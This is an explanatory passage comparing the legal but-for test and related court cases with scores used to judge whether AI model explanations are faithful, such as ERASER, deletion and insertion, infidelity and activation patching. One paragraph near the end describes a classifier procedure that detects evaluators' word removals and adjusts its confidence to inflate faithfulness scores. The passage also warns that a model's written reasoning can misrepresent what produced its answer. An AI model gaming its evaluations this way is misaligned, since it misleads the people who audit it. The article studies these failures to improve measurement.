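# Legal causation and the faithfulness of AI model explanations

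## What do courts and model explanations each mean by a cause?

Legal causation is the set of rules courts use to decide whether one person's conduct brought about another person's harm. In artificial intelligence research, an explanation of a model's output is called faithful when it describes what actually produced that output. The two ideas share a test. A judge in a negligence case considers whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. A researcher checking an explanation removes what it identifies as the cause, such as a word of the input or a piece of the network, and looks at whether the output changes.

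Lawyers have long debated the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, and they know where it fails. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either alone would have been enough, then under this test neither fire is a cause, because the house would have burned without it. Parts of a neural network can also duplicate each other, so the scores researchers use to certify explanations may fail in similar cases, and the lawyers' solutions may be useful there too. Some researchers have already drawn on legal tests. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing bad outcomes in systems of several AI agents, proves that on one simple class of models the method identifies the same causes as a tort-law test called NESS.

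### Cause in court

Tort law covers civil wrongs, mainly negligence, and usually remedies them with compensation. *Causation in the Law*, legal philosopher Michael Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that both tort and criminal courts in English-speaking legal systems divide causation into two parts. Cause-in-fact is the factual question of whether the conduct produced the harm. Proximate cause, which some lawyers prefer to call "legal cause", concerns how far liability should extend once the facts are established.

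Moore's example of a proximate-cause problem is *Regina v. Blaue*, an English criminal case. A man stabbed a woman, who died after refusing medical treatment for religious reasons, knowing that the refusal would kill her. She would have lived if he had not stabbed her, so the stabbing was a cause-in-fact of her death. A court must still decide whether her refusal relieves the attacker of responsibility, and lawyers disagree about whether that is a question of fact or of policy. The usual definitions of proximate cause, which require the cause to be direct and not remote or freakish, don't help much, and Moore calls them bromides. An explanation of a model's output makes a factual claim about a computation, so the relevant legal comparison is with cause-in-fact.

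The standard test for cause-in-fact is the but-for test, under which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a US Supreme Court job-discrimination case, put the test as an instruction that would also suit a laboratory experiment: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

The textbook illustration is *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, from 1968. On the morning of 1 January 1966, three night watchmen went to a London hospital. They had been vomiting since drinking tea a few hours earlier. The doctor on duty did not examine them, but told a nurse by telephone that they should go home and call their own doctors. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued. The hospital had failed in its duty of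 care, but she lost. According to the Law Gazette, the judge concluded that the antidote could not have reached her husband soon enough to save him, even if the doctor had examined him.

Lord Neuberger (2017), in *Implications of Tort Law decisions*, a speech he gave as President of the UK Supreme Court, used *Barnett* to illustrate a rule that any law student would once have called fundamental to negligence. The claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that the negligence caused the loss. To apply this test, the judge had to replace the failure to treat with prompt and proper treatment and work out what would then have happened, because nobody can simply delete a failure to treat.

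Many things count as causes under the but-for test. If one driver runs a red light, another fails to signal a turn, and they collide, the *Bostock* opinion counts both mistakes as but-for causes. Moore observes that oxygen in the air over England was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. Lawyers can accept this because they use the test as a filter. In a 2024 judgment about Japanese knotweed, Lord Stephens of the UK Supreme Court described its purpose as eliminating irrelevant causative factors, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Council wins Supreme Court appeal in landmark Japanese knotweed case* (2024). Excluding a real cause is a bigger problem than including too many, since the rules on proximate cause can still narrow down the causes that remain.

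Courts distinguish several ways that causes can combine. Causes are jointly necessary when the harm needed all of them and none was enough alone, as in the collision. In overdetermination, two or more causes operate together and each would have been enough alone, like the merging fires. In preemption, one cause produces the harm and so prevents another sufficient cause from doing so, as when one fire burns down the house before a second arrives. Moore reports that courts generally hold the defendant liable in all three situations, except when the defendant's fire came too late. The but-for test fully agrees with the courts only when the causes are jointly necessary.

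### Removing parts of a model

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. The number a neuron produces on a given input is its activation. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text and assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An attention head is a larger part of the network that carries information from one position in the text to another. Here, "component" means anything an explanation can name, whether a word of the input, a neuron, an attention head, a connection between them or a step of written reasoning.

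*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats such a network as a graph in which each component is a node and each connection is an edge from cause to effect. Given the input, the graph contains everything needed to account for the output. Anyone with full access to the network can read every value in it, change one, and rerun the rest of the computation.

Ablation makes use of this by replacing a component's value so that the component no longer carries its information. The replacement may be zero, the component's average value over a sample of text, or its value on some other input. Mueller illustrates the last with subject–verb agreement. Given the words "The manager", a language model should favour "is" over "are" as the next word. A researcher runs the model on "The managers" and records the activation of one component, such as an attention head, then runs the model on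 "The manager" with the recorded activation in place of the head's own. If the preference for "is" shrinks, the head was carrying some of the information that the subject is singular. If the preference doesn't change, the head fails the but-for test. As in *Barnett*, removing something means replacing it with something else, and the answer can depend on the replacement.

Three of the many forms of model explanation invite this kind of check. The most familiar identifies parts of the input. It may score every feature (one item of the input, such as a patient's age or a single word), or it may pick out a few words and present them as the model's reason, which researchers call a rationale. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods, including several of the most widely used, all work by removing features and measuring how the model's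 behaviour changes. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour they measure, and how they combine the results of many removals into one explanation. Occlusion, one of the simplest, sets one feature to zero, records how far the prediction falls, and restores the feature before moving to the next. Covert and colleagues trace the principle to John Stuart Mill's method of difference and to what psychologists call subtractive counterfactuals, in which people imagine an event away to see what it contributed. The but-for test in law uses the same principle.

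Covert and colleagues insist that these methods explain the model, not the world. If a hospital's model raises its estimate of a patient's risk because the patient is 80, a removal test can show that age affected the estimate, but not that age made the patient ill.

Some explanations describe a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that saying a circuit computes a function, or that an attention head mediates a behaviour, makes a causal claim. They want researchers to state exactly which quantity they claim to measure and which changes to the network would measure it.

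Written reasoning is the text in which a model lays out steps toward its answer. It is the easiest form of explanation to read and probably the easiest to be misled by. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) warns that such reasoning can look principled without reflecting the mechanism behind the prediction, and proposes a test. If the text presents step *k* as decisive, removing that step should lower the model's confidence proportionally, and supplying it alone should roughly recover the prediction.

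That warning rests on a distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is plausible when a reader finds it convincing, and faithful when it gives a true account of what the model did. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan, and the accompanying explanation says the applicant's income is too low for the sum. A loan officer would probably find that convincing. But if the model in fact responded to the applicant's postcode, the explanation is unfaithful, and the officer's agreement is no evidence about the model. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, since what a network did may strike everyone as bizarre.

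Replacing the human reader with a mechanical check does not automatically help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a tool that describes a network's internal state in a sentence. Researchers score the sentence by how well a second system, the reconstructor, can rebuild the state from it. The paper objects that a sentence can contain everything needed to rebuild the state and still include a false claim about what the state was doing. On this account, evidence about faithfulness comes instead from an intervention, in which researchers alter the state and observe how the model responds. In the paper's main example, such an intervention either confirms or refutes the explanation, and a footnote adds that the discussion does not depend on any particular theory of causation.

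That may well hold for the example, but it seems too hasty as a general rule. If two parts of a network do the same job, removing one doesn't change the output, and a true explanation that names that part will look false. The tester's theory of causation then matters a good deal.

### A but-for test on two components

A toy model with two components, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and an output $Y$ makes the problem easier to handle. Each component is on (1) or off (0), and ablating a component turns it off. In the run to be explained, both components are on and $Y = 1$. The function $v(S)$ gives the output of a run that keeps only the components in the set $S$ and ablates the rest. This notation is close to standard. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter presentation of Covert and colleagues' framework, observes that every removal-based explanation relies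 on a function like this, which gives the model's behaviour for each set of features.

Suppose first that $Y$ needs both components. Four runs exhaust the possibilities.

| Components kept ($S$) | Output $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| $A_1$ and $A_2$ | 1 |
| $A_1$ only | 0 |
| $A_2$ only | 0 |
| neither | 0 |

The but-for test for $A_1$ compares the run with everything in place to the run without $A_1$:

$$v(\{A_1, A_2\}) - v(\{A_2\}) = 1 - 0 = 1.$$

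The output would not have happened without $A_1$, so $A_1$ is a cause. The same subtraction for $A_2$, using $v(\{A_1\})$, also gives 1. These components are like the two careless drivers, and the test correctly identifies both as causes. For a larger network with components $N$, the effect of removing component $i$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, where $N \setminus \{i\}$ is every component except $i$.

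In the same notation, $A_1$ is the arsenic in *Barnett*, $A_2$ is the hospital's neglect and $Y$ is the death. The arsenic would have killed even without the neglect, so $v(\{A_1\}) = 1$ and the subtraction for the neglect gives $1 - 1 = 0$. The neglect alone would not have caused a death, so $v(\{A_2\}) = 0$ and the subtraction for the arsenic gives $1 - 0 = 1$. The test again gives the answer we want, that the arsenic was a cause of the death and the neglect was not.

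Model outputs are usually probabilities, or differences between probabilities, and removing a component may lower them only a little. How much this matters depends on what we measure, as Justice Scalia's baseball example in the US Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) shows. If the visiting team's first batter hits a home run and the visitors win 1–0, the win resulted from the home run. If they win 5–2, Scalia thought it would be odd to say so, because they would have won anyway. But if we measure the winning margin instead of the win, the home run makes a difference of one run in either game. Researchers face a similar choice, and Mueller notes that they often start with graded effects, then turn them into a yes or no by setting a threshold and keeping only the components above it as the circuit.

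A removal test on a network is therefore a but-for test, and it may fail in the same ways. If the toy model were changed so that either component was enough by itself, removing $A_1$ would leave $Y$ at 1, and so would removing $A_2$. The subtraction would give zero each time, as it did for the neglect in *Barnett*, which really did make no difference. Mueller argues that researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, have taken counterfactual tests of this sort for granted and therefore systematically miss redundant causes. How much this undermines current faithfulness scores depends on how each score is built and how much redundancy real networks contain.

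Unlike a researcher studying a neural network, a court cannot rerun the event. Moore's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the case of a defendant who destroys the life preserver on a tug before a crewman falls overboard and drowns. The court would have to judge whether anyone would have thought to use the life preserver, and thrown it in time and far enough. In *Burrage*, a man died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that the defendant sold him. Two medical experts testified, and neither could say whether he would have lived without the heroin, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The statute required the prosecution to prove that the heroin was a but-for cause of the death, and the US Supreme Court reversed the decision that had upheld the defendant's 20-year sentence.

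Sometimes courts make an exception to the rule instead. Neuberger describes the *Fairchild* case of 2002, in which a worker had breathed asbestos dust under two careless employers in turn and developed mesothelioma, a cancer. On the expert evidence, he had contracted it under only one of them, but nobody could tell which. The House of Lords let the claim succeed anyway. The judges would have needed no exception if they could have rerun the worker's life without one employer's dust and seen whether he still developed the disease.

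An auditor, meaning someone who checks an explanation of a model but did not produce it, can run the model a second time on the same input with one value changed and read the output. Mueller makes the related point that many rivals to the counterfactual account of causation are appealing because counterfactuals are hard to obtain, for instance in clinical trials, but inside a neural network they are easy to obtain.

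The advantage has limits. A rerun shows only the effect of the particular change the auditor made. Joshi and colleagues also caution that ablation studies typically support claims about a change's effect over a set of prompts. Such evidence does not by itself show what would have happened on one particular prompt, which is the kind of question a court has to answer. The number of possible runs is also a problem. Two components allow four different runs, and $n$ components allow $2^n$, which is more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred components. An auditor could in principle settle any but-for question about the network, but nobody can try every run, so the auditor has to choose a few.

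## Which causal question does each faithfulness score ask?

A faithfulness score is a rule for choosing a few of those runs and turning their outputs into one number. What a good number means depends on which runs are chosen. Some scores test necessity, which is whether the output would have disappeared without the parts the explanation names. Others test sufficiency, which is whether those parts would have produced the output by themselves. The rest test prediction by comparing the numbers the explanation gives to every feature with what happens when the input changes. Researchers call all three "faithfulness", though an explanation can do well on one score and badly on another.

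### Removing a rationale, or keeping nothing else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a widely used pair of scores for rationales. ERASER is a collection of seven language datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let $N$ be all the words of an input, $R$ the rationale, and $v(S)$ the probability the model gives its original answer when it sees only the words in $S$. Then

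$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = v(N) - v(N \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = v(N) - v(R).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after deleting the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything except the rationale, so lower is better. The name "sufficiency" is awkward because a high score means the rationale is insufficient. Either score can be negative, because a model sometimes becomes more confident after losing part of its input.

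On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues tested words picked by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the input. These words scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency. Random words scored 0.058 and 0.330, so on this dataset both scores at least distinguish LIME's explanations from random ones.

Comprehensiveness applies the but-for subtraction to a set of components instead of a single one, so a good result for the set may not hold for each member. In the toy model, $Y$ needs both $A_1$ and $A_2$. Suppose we add a third component, $A_3$, that has no effect, and an explanation names $A_1$ and $A_3$. Removing both turns the output off, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible value, although $A_3$ did nothing. A court would have the same problem if it asked whether a collision would have happened without both the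 careless driver and the passenger asleep in the back seat. The answer would be no, even though the passenger played no part in causing the collision.

The same explanation leaves out $A_2$ but still gets a perfect comprehensiveness score. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a check on whether the rationale includes all the features the prediction needed. It fails as that check here because, when an output needs several parts at once, removing any one of them destroys the output, so an explanation that names only one part gets a perfect score. Sufficiency detects the omission because $A_1$ and $A_3$ alone give an output of 0, which makes the sufficiency score 1, the worst value.

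Neither score penalises an explanation for including the idle component, so one that names all three components gets a perfect 1 for comprehensiveness and a perfect 0 for sufficiency. Naming the whole input gives a sufficiency score of 0 in any model, so comparing scores is only informative for rationales of limited length. For methods that rank words instead of selecting them, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results.

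The two scores are more closely related than their names suggest. Keeping only $R$ is the same run as removing everything outside $R$, so

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = \text{comprehensiveness}(N \setminus R).$$

A sufficiency test is thus also a but-for test, applied to everything the explanation left out. The explanation scores well if the output would have stayed the same without the omitted material.

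### Removing features in order

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map that ranks pixels by importance. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed scoring a heat map by working down its ranking. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels out of $d$, the two scores are, near enough,

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} v(N \setminus S_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} v(S_k).$$

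In practice, testers remove or restore pixels in batches and compute the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A good explanation has a low deletion score, because confidence should drop soon after the important pixels are removed, and a high insertion score, because confidence should recover soon after they are restored. Deletion tests necessity and insertion tests sufficiency, both at every length of explanation.

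Petsiuk and colleagues called these "causal metrics". They justify the deletion score by saying that removing the cause will force the model to change its decision. This is the but-for test, stated as if every cause had to pass it.

Deletion and insertion can favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduces a heat-map method based on a statistical measure of dependence. This method does best on deletion, while the method from RISE does best on insertion. The paper suggests that this is because sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. Deletion starts from the real image and stays near it for the first steps, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image, such as a black square, where scattered secondary details help the model more. The paper prefers deletion because of this difference in starting image.

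### Predicting the effect of a change

Many explanations attach a number $\phi_i$ to each feature, called its attribution. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, score the numbers by taking random sets $S$ of a fixed size, replacing the features in each set, and computing

$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; v(N) - v(N \setminus S)\Big).$$

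A higher score is better, and 1 is perfect. If the explanation gives a group of features a large total, removing that group should have a large effect.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, developed from an earlier correlation measure of this kind, replaces the correlation with a squared error. With $f$ the model, $x$ the input and $I$ a random change to it,

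$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the change in output that the attributions predict, and the second is the change that occurs. A lower score is better. An explanation can score well without naming anything necessary or sufficient, since it also gets credit for giving zero to a feature that had no effect.

The two scores differ in how much an explanation must get right. Suppose removing the first of three features lowers the output by 2 and removing either of the others changes nothing. Attributions of 3, 1 and 1 correlate perfectly with those effects, although they credit two features that had no effect. Infidelity penalises this error, but correlation, at least with sets of a fixed size, only measures whether some features matter more than others.

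The infidelity formula leaves the choice of changes $I$ open. Yeh and colleagues proved that several existing explanation methods each achieve the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes. If each change removes a single feature, the best method is occlusion, which lists the but-for effect of each feature separately. If the changes remove groups of features with certain weights, the best method is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. A developer can therefore pick one of these methods first and then choose changes that give it the lowest possible infidelity.

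### Noising and denoising

Inside a network, researchers often run removal tests on pairs of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris". Here the first is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted one. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces a component's value with its value from the corrupted prompt, and checks whether the model still answers "Rome". In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, puts in a component's value from the clean one, and checks whether the model now answers "Rome". The earlier experiment with "manager" and "managers" used noising.

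Heimersheim and Nanda interpret noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. The same interpretation still appears in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that grade other models' answers.

The reason lies in where each experiment starts. Noising starts from a run with everything the output needs. If replacing one component breaks the output, the rest of the network couldn't manage without it. Denoising starts from a run in which the output is missing. If restoring one component brings it back, that component was enough, given whatever the corrupted run still supplied. In the toy notation, with "off" as the corrupted value,

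$$\text{noising } i:\; v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \text{denoising } i:\; v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

When $Y$ needs both $A_1$ and $A_2$, noising gives 1 for each component and denoising gives 0. When either component is enough alone, noising gives 0 for each and denoising gives 1. Heimersheim and Nanda call these arrangements an AND gate and an OR gate, and stress that neither a noising result nor a denoising result implies the other. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third arrangement, in which the components' contributions add up and both procedures find every component. They also note that most circuit-finding methods use noising.

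The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both English sentences about where a landmark is. A component that registers only these shared facts has the same value in both runs, so neither noising nor denoising can find it. An experiment of this kind would likewise never find the oxygen over England, which passes the lawyers' but-for test for the defeat of the Armada.

In a denoising experiment, a component is "sufficient" if its clean value is enough to restore the output. In a model with several layers, that component may still be unable to do the task alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary. Denoising one component at a time identifies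 only the neuron as sufficient, because its clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps. But a circuit consisting of the neuron alone would fail, because without the head the neuron would have to compute its value from a corrupted input.

### What makes a circuit faithful, complete or minimal?

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced three scores for circuits. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes a sentence that stops just before a name. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to somebody, so the right answer is "Mary". They measured performance, $F$, as the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, averaged over examples. For the whole model, $M$, this was 3.56.

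They proposed a circuit $C$ of 26 attention heads and scored its faithfulness as

$$|F(M) - F(C)|,$$

where $F(C)$ is performance after knocking out the heads outside the circuit. Lower is better. The result was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This is ERASER's sufficiency score with a circuit in place of a rationale, except that the absolute value also penalises a circuit that outperforms the model.

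Many circuits can pass such a test, so sufficiency alone can't single out one of them as the explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that an automatic search on GPT-2 small, run from different random starting points, found several different circuits for the same task. Each circuit kept at least 82% accuracy with no more than 4.3% of the network's connections.

Wang and colleagues saw the problem. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side, and either one gives the answer. An explanation that names only one is faithful by their score, yet the model used both. They therefore added a completeness requirement: the circuit and the model should go on agreeing after any knockout. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

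$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ is the entire circuit that the explanation names, nothing is left of the explanation, while the model still answers correctly with its other circuit. The gap exposes the omission.

A large circuit has too many subsets to check them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, which suggested that their circuit was complete. They then ran a greedy search, which builds up $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as wide as possible. It found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full performance, which suggested that the circuit was incomplete.

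Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, objected that sampling subsets gives an unreliable estimate. They used a simpler test from earlier work, in which they removed the whole circuit and measured how well the rest of the model did the task. Lower performance is better, and chance level is ideal. Researchers call this test completeness too, although it is much closer to ERASER's comprehensiveness.

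The later test is roughly one case of Wang's definition, the case where $K$ is the whole circuit. In that case, the definition requires $F(M \setminus C)$ to be close to $F(\varnothing)$, the performance of a network with nothing left to do the task. When $K$ is empty, the definition requires faithfulness, but the later test drops this comparison and all the others. In the toy model where $Y$ needs both components, the circuit $\{A_1\}$ passes the later test because removing $A_1$ destroys the output, but it fails Wang's because $A_1$ alone produces nothing.

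Chen and colleagues found that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs every connection into each AND gate, but only one connection into each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best completeness, in the later sense, needs every connection into each OR gate, but only one into each AND gate. A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit and tests only one of these properties will therefore leave out real causes, at OR gates if the test is for faithfulness and at AND gates if it is for completeness.

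Wang's third score, minimality, looks for passengers. For each head $h$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{h\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. This is a but-for test on a single member, which the tester may run after removing some of the others. The idle component $A_3$ would fail it for every choice of $K$. All the heads in Wang's circuit passed, though for some of them the effect was only about 1% of the model's original performance.

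Each test misses something, so it makes sense to combine them. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### One model, three different winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out to locate exactly where scores for input explanations differ. They write each score in a single form, the faithfulness functional:

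$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the input and $s$ is the model's score for its original output. The distribution $\nu$ supplies the comparisons, which are altered inputs to compare with $x$. The assessment $\ell$ measures how strongly the model's response to each altered input supports the explanation. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. Comprehensiveness uses only one comparison, the input without the rationale, so there is nothing to average. Its assessment is the fall in the model's score.

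Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight published scores in this form and showed that each version ranks explanations in the same order as the original. Their three families of scores correspond to prediction, necessity and sufficiency.

| Claim tested | Score | Comparison | What favours the explanation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Infidelity | Random change to the input | Small squared error in the predicted change | Mean |
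| Prediction | Faithfulness correlation | Random set of fixed size replaced | Predicted and actual changes rise together | Correlation |
| Necessity | Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Large fall in the score | Single value |
| Necessity | Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features replaced, at several lengths | Large fall | Mean |
| Necessity | Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Large change, up or down | Mean |
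| Sufficiency | Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Small fall | Single value |
| Sufficiency | Insertion | Top-ranked features restored step by step | High score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | Small change, up or down | Mean |

The prediction gap on important features measures changes in either direction, so a feature that suppressed the output can score as high as one that produced it. A but-for test would not count the suppressing feature as a cause.

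The framework covers only changes to the input, so circuit scores fall outside it.

Shanklin and colleagues then proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict one another. Their example is a model with four features, all of which are turned on in the input being explained. Removing a feature means turning it off.

| Features kept | Model's score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
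| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |

Three explanations, P, Q and T, assign different attributions to the features. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two features with the highest attributions. For infidelity, each change removes one feature.

| Explanation | Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
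|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| T | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Keeping only Q's features, 2 and 3, lowers the score from 20 to 7, a fall of 13. Keeping only T's features, 3 and 4, lowers it to 6, a fall of 14, so Q does better on sufficiency. Removing Q's features leaves 1 and 4, with a score of 5 and a fall of 15. Removing T's features leaves 1 and 2, with a score of 1 and a fall of 19, so T does better on comprehensiveness.

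P gets a perfect infidelity score of 0 because its attributions are exactly the but-for effects of the four features. For example, removing feature 1 lowers the model's score from 20 to 8. P ranks last on the other two faithfulness scores because the effects of single removals poorly predict the effects of joint ones. Removing feature 3 lowers the model's score by 2 points and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19.

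The example does not depend on an unusual model. Turning on a feature never lowers the model's score, and dividing the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities without changing any ranking.

Reversals also occur in real data. DeYoung and colleagues report results for two common ways of ranking words, one using the model's attention weights and the other using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. On five of the seven datasets, gradients do better on comprehensiveness and attention does better on sufficiency. The sufficiency gaps are only 0.009 to 0.015, so any one of them could be noise, though all five are in the same direction.

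### An incomplete definition or a poor measurement?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such disagreements. People might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might agree on the general idea but leave some details open, or they might agree on exactly what to measure and differ only in how accurately they measure it. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second, and conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified".

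Their main argument is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and the usual forms of explanation are ambiguous. Highlighting three words might mean that the prediction depended on them, or that they were enough to support it. Each claim needs its own test. On this view, there is no one correct score, and testers have to justify their choice by the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues try to do this for the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit.

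Other researchers blame the scores. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who in 2020 applied reliability tests from psychology to scores for heat maps and found that the scores did not measure the same thing. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that faithfulness scores for written explanations can also disagree substantially.

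The four-feature example is strong evidence for Shanklin and colleagues' position. Its numbers are exact, with no sampling or noise, so measurement error can't explain the reversals. Tomsett's finding also fits that position, since scores that test different claims should diverge.

The two kinds of problem are easily confused, as the dispute over circuit completeness shows. Yu and colleagues raised a measurement problem, that a sample of subsets gives a poor estimate of Wang's quantity. But they responded by measuring a different quantity, and a circuit can pass their test while leaving out half of what the output needed.

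Still, a score can mislead even when everyone agrees on the claim it tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure, added to a text classifier, that detects when a tester has removed words and adjusts the classifier's confidence to suit the test. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the classifier's performance on the task itself. In a sense 0.65 is the right answer to the but-for question, because the altered classifier would have been less confident without those words. But removing almost any other words would have had much the same effect, since the classifier responds to the removal itself rather than to what the words mean.

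## What is a cause compared with when it is removed?

The altered classifier could detect a tester's deletions because a text with words missing doesn't look like ordinary text. Removing a component always means replacing it with something, and "the output without this component" is undefined until the tester chooses the replacement. Lawyers have the same difficulty with "the harm without the defendant's conduct". They usually solve it by comparing the conduct with what the defendant should have done, an approach that works well for some explanations of models and hardly at all for others.

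### A barge with no life buoy

Moore's example of the destroyed life preserver is a variation on a real case in which the life preserver was never provided. Judge Ward (1920) described the facts in a US appeals court opinion, *New York Cent. R. v. Grimstad*. A tug bumped a barge at a Brooklyn pier. The barge captain's wife felt the shock, came out of the cabin and found her husband, who could not swim, in the water about ten feet away. She ran back for a line, but when she returned he had disappeared. A jury found the railroad company that owned the barge negligent for not equipping it with life preservers.

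Ward had to decide which equipment was at issue before he could consider what difference it would have made. A life-preserver would have been useless to the captain because people put it on before they enter the water, so Ward took the complaint to cover life buoys, which people throw to someone who has already fallen in. He could then imagine the barge with a buoy on board, but nothing showed whether the wife would have thrown it in time or whether it would have saved her husband. Ward thought the jury's answer was "pure conjecture and speculation", and the court reversed the judgment against the railroad.

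In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore separates this kind of ignorance from a vagueness that would remain even if the court knew everything. If a defendant destroyed a life preserver, we can imagine in different ways that she didn't. Heavy seas might have destroyed it instead, or she might have left it alone because she had already pushed the victim overboard and nobody else was around to throw it. The victim drowns in both versions, even though the defendant doesn't destroy the life preserver. Full access to a neural network solves Ward's problem, but the vagueness Moore describes remains.

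Courts in negligence cases use a rule to narrow the choice of comparison. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, describes how to apply the but-for test carefully. The court identifies the injury and the negligent conduct, then imagines the conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent, with nothing else changed. Finally, it asks whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury.

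Suppose a speeding driver hits a pedestrian and argues that he couldn't have stopped in time at a safe speed either. Under the rule, the court imagines the same car on the same road at a safe speed, so his argument may succeed. If the court instead imagined him not driving at all, his argument would automatically fail, because he wouldn't have hit the pedestrian. Robertson also mentions a man who hurts himself by misusing a product and sues the manufacturer for not warning him. If he admits that he wouldn't have read a warning, he will probably lose, because the court imagines the same product with a warning and he would still have been hurt.

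### The speeding or the driving?

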